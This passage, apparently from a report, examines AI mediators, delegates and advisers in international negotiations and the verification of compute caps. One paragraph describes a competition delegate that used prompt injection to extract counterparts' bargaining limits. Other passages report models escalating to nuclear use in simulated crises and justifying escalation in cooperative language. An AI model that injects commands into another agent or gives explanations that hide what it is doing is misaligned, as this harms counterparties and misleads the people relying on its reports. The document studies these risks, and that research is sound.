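The quality of the trade depends on how accurate the points are, and people are not always sure of their own priorities. In an experiment reported in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), participants divided 100 points among four issues before a dispute and restated their preferences after it. The average rank correlation between the two answers was 0.58, where 1 would mean that nobody changed the order. If A had confused its first and third issues, so that the pause was really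 worth 30 points and the computing centre 60, the package above would give A 60 points instead of 75. An interviewer can reduce such mistakes by asking about concrete choices, such as how much computing A would give up for another month's pause.

Each party then briefs its AI delegate. The brief needs to cover the party's priorities, the worst terms it would accept, what the delegate may reveal, and which decisions the delegate must bring back to a person. Writing this brief is harder for governments than for companies. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, point out that a government may pursue security, economic advantage and its own political survival at the same time, and that it often needs approval at home for whatever it signs. A delegate that follows the foreign ministry's brief could therefore still negotiate a treaty that the legislature rejects.

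The delegates pass their parties' private positions to an AI mediator, which searches for packages of terms that both sides would like. Ten issues with four options each make more than a million possible packages, of which human negotiators might discuss a few dozen. A program can score all of them against both sides' priorities and discard any package if another is better for both. But the value of one term often depends on another. For example, a long pause may be worth little to either side without inspections. A language model can account for these connections and suggest terms that neither side had listed.

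The mediator returns a draft to the people in charge, who accept it, reject it or explain what is wrong with it. The mediator uses their objections to improve the next draft. If A turns down a pause because it doesn't exempt safety research, the mediator can look for an exemption narrow enough for B to accept.

### Adviser, delegate or mediator

A government could adopt only part of the process. It could use AI just to advise its own negotiators, let AI delegates bargain on both sides, or agree with its rival on a neutral AI mediator.

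| Arrangement | Whom the AI serves | What the AI can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to one side | One party, whose own people do the talking | That party's secrets and public information | It has to guess what the other side would accept |
| Delegates on both sides | Each delegate serves its own party | Its own party's secrets | Delegates can bluff, reach deadlock or trick one another |
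| Neutral mediator | All the parties | Whatever each party chooses to tell it | Parties have reasons to mislead it, and must trust whoever runs it |

Of the three roles, an AI adviser is the easiest to adopt, because nobody needs a rival's permission to use one. But it helps least in reaching agreement, since two good advisers may each recommend holding out for better terms. AI delegates can exchange far more offers than people can, but they still represent parties with conflicting interests. Only an AI mediator can compare both sides' private positions and find a deal that neither side can see. It is the hardest to set up, because rivals must first agree on who builds it and what it may remember.

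### Experiments with mediators

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described it in a 2024 *Science* paper, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's common ground, a second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predicted rankings to pick a winner. Members criticised the winning draft and the system revised it. The topics included immigration, Brexit, the minimum wage and climate change, according to *Will LLMs become the ultimate mediators for better and for worse*.

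More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the research. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided after the process. The result is a good starting point because it shows that an AI system can write something that people with opposing views will endorse. But the participants didn't have to divide anything up or give away money, territory or a technical lead, and nobody gained by keeping secrets. People can endorse a statement about immigration and still disagree about how many immigrants to admit.

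Hale and Gratch tested a mediator in disputes where the parties did have something to lose. Each of their 164 human participants played an online seller whose buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the wrong one had arrived. The two argued about a refund, apologies, and the bad reviews they had given each other. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had a novice human mediator from a crowd-work site, and others had none. Sellers could earn a bonus for a deal that matched their stated priorities, and nobody earned one if the parties walked away.

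With the AI mediator, 47.3% of disputes ended without a deal, compared with 54.2% with no mediator and 58.0% with a human one. Each group had only 50 to 59 disputes, and differences this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.53), so the experiment did not show that AI mediation prevents deadlock.

It did find that the mediators worked differently. The AI suggested a trade between issues at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for the humans. One of its messages proposed that the buyer apologise while the seller removed a review and gave 20% store credit. A typical human message said only that both sides would have to compromise. Sellers also expressed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI's messages than before them, though another language model scored these emotions and agreed only moderately with human raters about anger. The AI's advantage in the two sides' combined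 points seemed to grow when their priorities differed more, as one would expect if it was finding trades, but this result was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

Hale and Gratch acknowledge that professional mediators might have done better than novices, and that an AI always played the buyer. For rival states, a more important limitation is that both kinds of mediator could see each side's priorities, which rivals would have a reason to hide.

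### Experiments with delegates

Companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI delegates, according to MIT Sloan (2026). Walmart began using a system from Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that were too numerous for its staff to handle one by one.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiment, a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries each wrote instructions for an AI delegate. Every delegate then bargained with every other, in about 120,000 negotiations. One scenario was the sale of a chair, where a better price for one side was worse for the other. The other two, a tenancy and a job offer, had several issues to trade. Every delegate ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared instructions rather than models.

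Delegates with friendlier instructions reached more deals, but they earned fewer points per deal than colder delegates. Their advantage came from avoiding deadlock, where both sides get nothing. Delegates with more dominant instructions earned more points from their deals, but they and their counterparts created less value in total. These are correlations between outcomes and the instructions people chose to write, so another feature of the friendly instructions may explain part of the difference.

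The delegate with the best combined results had instructions to prepare at length before making an offer. It had to work out its goals, its walk-away price, the other side's likely priorities and several possible strategies, and to keep this analysis from its counterpart. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming value for itself, and the 97th for how satisfied its counterparts were.

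The delegate that claimed the most value for itself did so through prompt injection, a form of cheating that hides commands in a message so that the model reading it obeys them. The commands made its counterparts reveal their bargaining positions, and it then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. Its counterparts' satisfaction ratings put it in the bottom 4%. A party might not care about that in a single negotiation over a chair, but two states that must cooperate for decades would care a great deal. A delegate that reveals the worst terms its government would accept could also do more damage than a clumsy diplomat.

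### Advice to governments in a crisis

AI systems give worse advice on the harder problems that governments face than on negotiations over chairs and jerseys. *AI on the Frontline* (Freeman and Bussemaker, 2025) tested six leading models for the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a non-governmental organisation that works on peace negotiations. The models were asked for advice on situations in Syria, Sudan and Mexico, and two five-person teams of IFIT researchers scored the answers on ten dimensions. The models gave advice without first making the basic checks that a human mediator would make. A year later, IFIT tested newer versions of the models on the same three scenarios. IFIT's *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing* (2026) reports that the models had improved, but none reached the pass mark of 50 points.

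Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of research on AI and related fields, mainly by title and abstract, and found only 12 papers that evaluated AI for foreign policy. They think there are so few partly because foreign policy is hard to evaluate. Governments hide their preferences, nobody can observe what would have happened under different advice, and people disagree about what counts as success. They recommend testing small, well-defined tasks and leaving people to combine the results. This approach suits the stages of a negotiation. For example, a tester can check whether a system recorded a party's priorities correctly without judging whether the final treaty was wise.

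Researchers have also run simulated crises in which language models advised or led states, and the models often escalated. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises two such studies. In an early one by Rivera and colleagues, all five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues found much the same in 12 newer models.

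In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match. In every game, at least one side made nuclear threats or preparations. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident in the game escalated a lesser nuclear action.

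No model ever made a concession, which is the most important finding for negotiation. The menu had eight conciliatory options, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and the models used none of them in 329 turns. They sometimes reduced the violence but didn't offer the other side anything. Deadlines also seemed to make GPT-5.2 far more aggressive. It won none of its open-ended games and 75% of those with a deadline, where it was much more willing to use nuclear weapons. Diplomats often set deadlines to force a deal, and a delegate that behaved like this might escalate as time ran out. Payne cautions that other features of the scenarios with deadlines may have contributed. The game also cast one of the leaders as a risk-taker, and no people played it for comparison.

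Models look more restrained when they give one-off advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked each model to recommend an action for a real state. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers. They recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.

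The advice was inconsistent, though. The researchers asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. The advice also depended on which country was asking. Averaged across the models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the advice was for North Korea and 10% when it was for the United States. This gap may reflect differences in the states' nuclear doctrines, which some of the models' reasoning mentioned, rather than bias.

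The same benchmark included 25 scenarios about whether to cooperate with an arms-control agreement. Two models, GLM and Gemini, advised against cooperating about 70% of the time. But the models could only choose between cooperating and not cooperating. Real negotiators can also make conditional offers, and leaving out that option can make a negotiator who is willing to cooperate look opposed to it. When the researchers repeated a few of these questions with "None of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions.

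An AI adviser's explanations may give a misleading picture of its advice. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of business students in four simulations, three of which had two rounds. The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. All six models, like the students, took more severe actions in the second round. Yet the models mostly justified their choices in the language of stability and cooperation, so a minister who read only the explanations could miss the escalation.

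### A limit on every mediator

Even a neutral, secure mediator that is excellent at searching for packages of terms depends on what the parties tell it. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that this limits what any mediator can achieve.

Suppose a seller values an object at *s* and a buyer values it at *b*. Each knows only their own value, and each value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Whenever *b* is greater than *s*, both could gain from a trade, with a total gain of *b* − *s* to share.

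A mediator could ask for both values and, if the buyer's is higher, set the price halfway between them. But this rewards dishonesty. A buyer with a value of 0.8 who expects an honest seller gains 0.16 on average by telling the truth, and about 0.21 by claiming a value of 0.53. By lying, the buyer loses some deals but gets a better price on the rest. The seller has the same reason to overstate their value.

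If both sides expect this and respond as well as they can, then in one equilibrium the buyer reports ⅔*b* + 1/12 and the seller reports ⅔*s* + 1/4. They trade only if the buyer's report is at least as high as the seller's, which happens when *b* − *s* is at least 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.8 reports about 0.62 and a seller with a value of 0.6 reports 0.65, so they don't trade, although any price between 0.6 and 0.8 would have left both better off.

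Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other rule does better in this example. More generally, they proved that no rule can secure every worthwhile trade when the parties have private values, can walk away, can't be sure that a worthwhile deal exists, and have nobody to subsidise them.

The size of the loss follows from the distribution of the gap between the values, *x* = *b* − *s*. For positive gaps, the probability density is 1 − *x*.

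- If every worthwhile trade happened, the average gain would be ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 1/6.
- If only trades with a gap of at least 1/4 happen, the average gain is ∫<sub>1/4</sub><sup>1</sup> *x*(1 − *x*) d*x* = 9/64.

The best possible rule therefore captures (9/64) ÷ (1/6) = 27/32 of the available gain, or about 84%. It misses about 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

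A mediator could remove the incentive to lie by charging the buyer only *s*, the lowest price the seller says they would accept, and paying the seller *b*, the highest price the buyer says they would pay. Neither could then improve their own price by lying. But the mediator would lose *b* − *s* on every trade, which is the entire gain from the trade.

Verifiable disclosure can remove this loss, but a more capable AI mediator can't, because the loss comes from the parties' incentive to mislead the mediator. If the buyer can prove that they value the item at 0.8 and the seller can prove that they value it at 0.6, the mediator can propose a price of 0.7 and both should accept. Rivals will need some protection, such as sealed hardware or an agreement to disclose only on agreed conditions, before they prove anything so sensitive.

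The theorem is less discouraging when both sides know that conflict would be very destructive. In the earlier example, A didn't know whether B was weak or strong, but a division that gave A 45 would have left both sides better off than fighting in either case. A mediator could therefore have proposed it without learning any secrets. A might still have refused and gambled on getting 80. But fear of a shared catastrophe makes it more likely that some deal is better for both sides than conflict, whatever their secrets are.

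### Different ideas of a fair split

Disclosure would not settle the clashing demands described earlier. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021), argues that superintelligent bargainers could still fail to reach a deal if they disagreed about which agreements were acceptable. His example is the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people would both rather go to a concert together than go alone, but one prefers Stravinsky and the other prefers Bach. The numbers below are one possible set of payoffs.

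| | B goes to Stravinsky | B goes to Bach |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Stravinsky** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | Both get 0 |
| **A goes to Bach** | Both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A can argue for Stravinsky because it gives the larger total, 5 instead of 4, while B can argue for Bach because it treats them equally. Both principles are reasonable, but if each person follows their own, both sit alone and get nothing. Being smarter doesn't help, because neither has made a mistake that the other could correct.

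Trying to outguess each other can also turn out badly. The game has an equilibrium in which each person goes to their favourite concert two-thirds of the time, and they miss each other in five cases out of nine. A gets 1.33 on average and B gets 0.67. Each would do better if they always met at the other's favourite concert.

Torges's more serious example is two AI systems dividing a territory, where one makes a final offer and war follows if the other refuses. A system might refuse, even though war would be destructive, if it had committed itself to rejecting unfair offers so that others couldn't exploit it. It might have picked up this commitment in training or by imitating people. People differ about what is fair. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Torges cites research in which the average offer from Western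 students was usually between 42% and 48%, while averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. AI systems from separate developers might differ in the same way.

Reasonable agents could try to agree on what makes a bargaining rule fair before applying it to their own case, but Torges argues that choosing the principle is itself a bargain, because every principle favours somebody. A knows that maximising the total leads to Stravinsky, and B knows that equality leads to Bach. They could toss a coin, but that gives A an average of 3 and B only 1.5, so B could object to the coin as well. In Torges's words, there are "incompatibility problems all the way down". He grants that advanced systems might still reason their way to a rule both could accept, but he sees no guarantee that developers' training would produce systems that reason this way.

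His argument shows that agreement isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that agreement is unlikely. People face the same regress and often escape it by following a precedent or splitting things equally. The order of moves can also decide the outcome. If A has visibly bought a ticket for Stravinsky, B does best to go too. Between rival states, though, this reward for moving first can start the commitment race described earlier.

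Torges thinks today's developers are better placed to solve the problem than the more capable systems that will follow them. The developers don't yet know which rule would favour them, so they have less reason to fight over it and a strong reason to avoid conflict. Two governments could likewise choose a mediator and its rule for dividing gains before they know what their first dispute will be about. Finnveden similarly suggests that people agree to trust a forecasting method before they see its answers. Torges warns that a close race makes it harder for developers to coordinate, because each may settle its design before seeing what the others have chosen.

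### How a bad deal shows itself

A bad deal brokered by an AI can look good when it is signed, because both sides have agreed to it and the AI has given a friendly explanation for every term. Negotiators can check for problems before they sign.

The people the delegate represents can first check whether it understood them by ranking the draft against several other packages, without knowing which one the AI recommended. If they put the draft near the bottom, the delegate has misread their priorities. A second search by a different system may also find a package that both sides prefer, which would mean the mediator missed a better deal.

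The parties can check whether the terms are arbitrary by running the mediator several times with the same information. If five runs produce five very different deals, the one they sign would depend on chance. They can also swap the names in a made-up dispute while leaving each side's interests and circumstances unchanged. If the terms then favour one name, the mediator isn't neutral.

Leaks leave a different pattern, in which a party repeatedly settles at the worst terms it had privately said it would accept. One such settlement may be a coincidence, but if it keeps happening, the other side has probably found out the limit. Messages that contain instructions instead of offers are a more direct sign of a leak, which is a good reason to keep full records of what delegates send one another.

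Both sides accept some drafts only because the wording is vague. To check for this, each side can separately write down what the draft requires in a few specific cases. For a pause in AI training, they might consider whether a developer may retrain an old model, or train a new one in a third country. If their answers differ, they have not yet agreed on what to do.

Other faults appear only after signing. A party that feels cheated may ask to reopen the terms, interpret every clause as narrowly as it can, or refuse to use the same mediator again. It may also quietly break the agreement, which the other side will notice only if it can check compliance.

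## Monitoring compliance with an agreement

Suppose the United States and China agree to cap the amount of computing used to train any one AI model. Each would obey the cap if the other did, but suspects the other of secretly planning to exceed it. They need verification, a process that gives each side evidence of whether the other is complying.

Two design studies describe how monitoring might work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a limit on large training runs as one of its main examples. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers any rule about AI work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. It is a working paper from the research organisation RAND, informed by 18 expert interviews and released before peer review. Both studies assume that a government will spend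 heavily on cheating, and both report that much of the technology they describe is unbuilt or untested.

### Choosing a rule that others can check

A ban on "dangerous AI" would be hard to verify because experts can't yet reliably tell which models are dangerous. A cap on computing power is cruder but easier to check. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so it leaves evidence before the model is finished. Testing the models that a country releases would reveal much less, since the country could keep its largest one secret.

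A fixed cap on the computing used to train a model weakens over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. After two years at that rate, a developer working under a cap of 100 units could train a model that would have needed 900 units at the start. The parties would have to keep lowering the cap, which would bring smaller and smaller data centres under inspection, or accept that it only delays more capable models. Models can also gain abilities by using more computing when they answer questions, which a cap on training doesn't limit.

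Governments that can't agree on a cap could start by giving each other notice. Daley considers an agreement under which each side declares its largest training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them. This would make surprises less likely without slowing anyone down.

AI contributes little at this stage. It could help estimate how fast the cap is weakening, but the governments have to choose the number.

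### Declaring chips and sites

Each government then lists its large data centres, the chips in each one and the work they do. Inspectors visit the sites, count a random sample of the chips, and install cameras so that nobody can move chips unnoticed between visits.

Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centres. Twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each might together train a model that would otherwise need one site with 100,000, and the smaller sites are much easier to hide. New chips are the easiest to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. But millions of chips were already in use when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they knew of no central register of the chips' locations.

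AI could match serial numbers across sales, shipping and customs records, and watch footage from hundreds of sites at once. But it can't get inspectors the access they need, because visits, cameras and company records all require the consent of the government under inspection, which must also make its own companies cooperate.

### Six sources of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle check every part of a declaration, so a government that defeats one still has to defeat the others. Baker and colleagues discuss AI mainly as an auditor of the technical evidence. The uses in the last three rows of the table are plausible extensions of that idea.

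| Layer | Evidence it provides | What it requires | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip has run | Chips that both sides trust, which may mean replacing existing ones | Comparing the records with the declared work |
| Network taps | Copies of the data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have examined, installed at every site | Spotting traffic that doesn't fit the declared work |
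| Physical sensors | Power use and other signs of activity | Sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and a trusted place to repeat some of the work | Estimating how much computing the readings imply |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Safe channels and protection from reprisals | Translating and sorting reports |
| Interviews | Admissions and inconsistent answers | Access to staff | Comparing answers with one another and with records |
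| National intelligence | Information from spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Capable agencies, but no consent | Searching large collections of messages and images |

The three technical layers could be the most precise, but they need the most preparation. Accurate measurements might require a sensor or a tap on every chip, which would take millions of devices. Monitors could use far fewer, perhaps one for each rack of computers, if they accepted larger errors.

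The three layers that rely on people could start sooner. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for its Gemini models. A government planning a secret run would have to keep a team like that quiet or manage with a much smaller one. AI progress weakens this check if AI systems do more of the engineering, because fewer people will know enough to expose a violation.

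Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement, since a government can build a data centre underground or disguise it as something else. AI can examine every new image of a country, but it can't find what the images don't show. However, hiding a data centre takes extra contractors, any of whom might reveal it.

Past treaties offer some guidance on how to combine these sources. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. International inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. The paper recommends remote monitoring as the main source of evidence for an AI treaty, with visits to sites where something looks wrong, though its frequent use by inspectorates doesn't prove that it works better. The paper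 also predicts a shortage of inspectors. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI that could read code and logs reliably would help most with this shortage.

### Comparing the evidence with the declarations

In an approach called compute accounting, monitors only have to show that the chip use they can't explain adds up to too little computing for a forbidden run.

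Suppose the cap is 10 million chip-hours. A site with 20,000 chips has 43.2 million chip-hours available over 90 days. If monitors confirm how the site used 36 million of them, 7.2 million remain unexplained, which is below the cap. But two such sites together have 14.4 million unexplained chip-hours, enough for a forbidden run if they cooperate. Monitors therefore have to add up the unexplained time at all the sites a government could combine.

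One way to confirm declared work is to repeat some of it. The operator provides the code and data for a randomly chosen piece of work, and a computing centre that both sides trust runs it again to see whether the results match. If 1% of the declared work is false, and every false piece fails the test, the chance that 300 random checks find none of it is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. These 300 checks are enough whatever the size of the site. However, the two sides would first have to build a centre they both trust, and operators would have to send it their most valuable code.

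Baker and colleagues compare three options for who or what should examine that code. A fixed program is predictable, but its designers must foresee every trick. Human auditors can follow up a suspicion, but they remember the secrets they see. An AI auditor could also follow up suspicions, and its operators could wipe its memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues are unsure when AI will be capable and reliable enough to do this, and an AI auditor would also need sealed hardware or something similar to stop leaks.

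Limits on the connections between chips would work without anyone having to read code. Separate groups of chips that train a model together must exchange a lot of data, while a group that answers text questions sends and receives very little. Scher and Thiergart worked through the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, with chips in groups of 128. Ordinary training would need about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction between groups. Answering questions would need about 85 kilobytes per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

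Newer methods let groups of chips compress their data and exchange it less often, which might reduce the bandwidth needed for training to 13.1 megabytes per second. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes per second. Training would then be about 100 times slower, but the chips could still run models that answer questions. Inspectors could enforce the limit with special network equipment, visits and cameras. The figures are only illustrative, and the method could fail if developers learn to train with much less communication. It would also hinder permitted work that produces images or video.

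### How much detection is enough?

Monitoring doesn't have to catch every violation to deter cheating. Suppose a government gains 10 by cheating if nobody detects it and loses 30 if somebody does. If the probability of detection is *d*, the expected gain is 10(1 − *d*) − 30*d* = 10 − 40*d*, so the government should expect to lose by cheating whenever *d* is above 0.25.

In general, if a government gains *G* from undetected cheating and loses *L* when it is caught, the detection rate must exceed *G*/(*G* + *L*) to deter cheating. If the government values a secret lead in AI at 90 instead of 10, the threshold rises from 25% to 75%. The threat of punishment also has to be believable. In the original example, if other governments punish only half the violations they detect, and the cheater otherwise keeps its 10, the detection rate must exceed 50%.

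Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared chips. Suppose monitors would detect violations with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 60% and 20%, respectively. A rational cheater would use undeclared chips, because that violation is the least likely to be detected, and would expect to gain 2. Better AI for reading the declared logs would not change that figure. AI is most useful where monitors have plenty of data, and they have the least data about sites they don't know exist.

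Several weak sources of evidence can be enough together. If six independent sources each had only a 5% chance of exposing a hidden site, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 26%, just above the threshold in the first example. But the sources would not be fully independent if the same AI model interpreted the evidence from all six, because one blind spot in the model could make them all miss the site.

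### What to do when an alarm sounds

Even an accurate monitoring system may raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an AI system monitors 1,000 sites, one of which is cheating. It has a 95% chance of flagging the cheating site and a 2% chance of flagging each honest one. It would therefore flag about 20 honest sites and at most one cheating site.

- The cheating site produces 0.95 alarms on average.
- The 999 honest sites produce 0.02 × 999 = 19.98 alarms.

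That makes about 21 alarms, of which more than 95% are false. A government that imposed sanctions after every alarm would therefore almost always punish an innocent site.

The alarms are still useful because they narrow the search from 1,000 sites to 21. Suppose inspectors then apply a second test to those sites, with the same error rates but errors independent of the first test's. On average, 0.9 cheating sites and 0.4 honest ones would fail both tests, so a double alarm would be correct about 69% of the time. That would justify a thorough inspection, but not ending the treaty. The second test should use a different kind of evidence, because unusual but innocent work might cause a false alarm in both tests if they used the same method.

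Two governments could also interpret the same alarm differently. A government that believes one site in ten is cheating, instead of one in 1,000, would calculate that 84% of first alarms are true. To avoid arguing about this in a crisis, the governments could agree beforehand on what follows an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest that monitors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, and then ask to see more sensitive records. In extreme cases, they could demand that the operator switch off its chips during the investigation. Governments could also impose partial penalties, so that a cheater can't hide a large violation behind a series of ambiguous small ones.

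Governments may be reluctant to start this process when it means accusing a powerful country or its ally. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would therefore let unusual readings trigger inspections automatically. At the error rates above, inspectors would visit about 20 compliant sites for every one in violation, so the parties would have to treat visits as routine.

The error rates of such a system are unknown. Monitors could estimate its detection rate by staging violations at volunteer sites, and its false alarm rate by fully investigating a random sample of sites. Both estimates might be too optimistic, because a real cheater would try methods that the test's designers hadn't thought of. Daley notes that AI can help with evasion as well as monitoring.

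Even with better estimates, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but as Daley explains, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The two sides also disagreed on other points, and the treaty signed that year didn't cover underground tests. If an AI system estimated a 69% chance that a site had broken the cap, political leaders would have to decide whether that counted as a breach.

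### Using AI for older treaties

Governments could try using AI to monitor existing weapons agreements. In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would help enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention bans biological weapons, but its members have never agreed on a way to verify compliance, and their last major attempt failed in 2001.

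Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could make better use of the information members already share, though it can't supply inspection powers they have refused to grant. Members can submit voluntary reports each year, in various formats and languages. An AI system could compare these reports with scientific papers, budgets and purchases, and flag oddities such as an active laboratory that suddenly stops publishing. Human analysts would review the flags, and governments could then ask one another for explanations.

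Much of the necessary information is secret. Of the 113 countries that submitted reports in the year the article cites, 74 restricted access to them. A system that used only public reports would cover the other 39, and might flag the most open countries most often. If countries that publish more get more flags, the system may be measuring openness instead of risk. A dishonest government could also publish false information to mislead the system.

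Trump gave few details of his plan. The convention's working group met in December 2025 and produced only draft reports, which recommended a new group on compliance and verification. Members scheduled four more meetings for 2026. The Georgetown article recommends a one-year voluntary trial that uses existing reports and public data. The trial's success would depend partly on whether the flags lead to useful exchanges between governments.

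Nuclear weapons are easier to observe. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Russia had already suspended its participation and opposed intrusive inspections. Before the treaty expired, the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposed an interim agreement that would keep the treaty's limits and use satellites to check compliance.

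The two governments would make their missiles easier to observe by satellite. They could open silos as a satellite passed, paint identifying marks on mobile launchers, and uncover the parts of a missile that carry its warheads. AI would help detect, classify and count bombers in radar and optical images. Satellites can't distinguish a real warhead from a decoy, so they could establish only the maximum number of warheads on the missiles. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that some uncertainty would remain, but expects such an agreement to be easier to negotiate than one with on-site inspections.

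AI can speed up the counting of missiles in satellite images without inspectors on the ground, but governments still have to cooperate by opening their silo doors. This approach would work less well for a cap on AI training, because satellite images don't show what a chip is computing.

### Can anyone count and cap AI?

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that AI is too general a technology for arms control. They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument. The same model can draft a legal document and then a fraudulent email, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that governments can't count and cap AI as they do missiles, and that they can't inspect or limit the computing time, models, talent and electricity behind it either.

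The best reply is that a cap on training runs limits how much computing goes into one run, and chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. Nobody has to count AI systems or classify their uses. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to keep advanced chips from its rivals, which also requires knowing where the chips go. They acknowledge that smuggling and cloud services already undermine American controls, which is as much a problem for their alternative as for a treaty.

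Their objection is stronger against a rule that allows large models for medicine but forbids them for weapons, since one model might do both. A cap avoids this problem only by blocking useful models along with dangerous ones. Governments would have to decide whether the extra safety is worth that loss.

### Can monitoring make rivals want restraint?

Daley makes a more basic objection, that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. If a government expects its lead in AI to bring lasting dominance, it has little reason to accept monitoring that might make it lose that lead. Dodge and Hochberg think China would sign an agreement only to gain an advantage, and would then cheat while American companies obeyed the law.

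Some rivals share an interest in restraint but can't act on it without monitoring. In the earlier example of two developers, mutual restraint is worth 60 to each. Suppose a developer that cheats gets 80 if nobody notices, but only 30 if its rival detects the cheating early and starts racing too. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating has an expected value of 80 − 50*d*, which is less than 60 when *d* is above 40%. Monitoring at that level makes restraint worthwhile for both, even if nobody punishes the cheater.

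If winning the race alone were worth 200 instead of 80, the detection rate would have to be above 82%. If one developer preferred an open race to mutual restraint, no detection rate would make it want the agreement. Daley's objection therefore holds for some rivals. He thinks rivals are most likely to accept monitoring when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last.

Monitors also have to detect a violation early, as in the example of a rising power. Detection would be too late once the developer had finished the forbidden model and copied it.

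Even governments that both want a cap may refuse the monitoring it needs. The records that show compliance can also show how quickly a country could mobilise its chips and where it is weak, and better AI can infer more from the same records. Daley describes a possible spiral in which a government that fears spying shares less, its rival becomes more suspicious and demands more access, and that demand deepens the first government's fear. A more powerful AI monitor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach, unless both sides can control what it reveals.

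## Using an AI inspector to read secrets without leaking them

An inspector who checks a country's claims may also learn how to attack it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries on the brink of war over territory. One of them could prove its military strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover its weak point.

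In the earlier example of private information, A didn't know whether B was weak or strong. A demanded 80 and fought whenever B was strong, which left A with an expected 10 and B with 50. Now suppose B also has a vulnerable base at one of two sites. If A made a surprise attack on the right site, A would gain 10 and B would lose 30, but if A attacked the wrong one, A would lose 15. A won't attack on a guess, because its expected payoff would be 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5.

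If a strong B admits inspectors, A lowers its demand to 50. That would leave B with 50, the same as it expects from a war. But A now knows where the base is and attacks it, which leaves B with 20. B therefore refuses the inspection, and they fight.

An inspector that reported only B's strength would solve the problem. A would get 50 instead of 10, and could pay B part of the difference for agreeing to the inspection. A human inspector would remember where the base is, but operators could wipe an AI inspector's memory after it gave the agreed answers.

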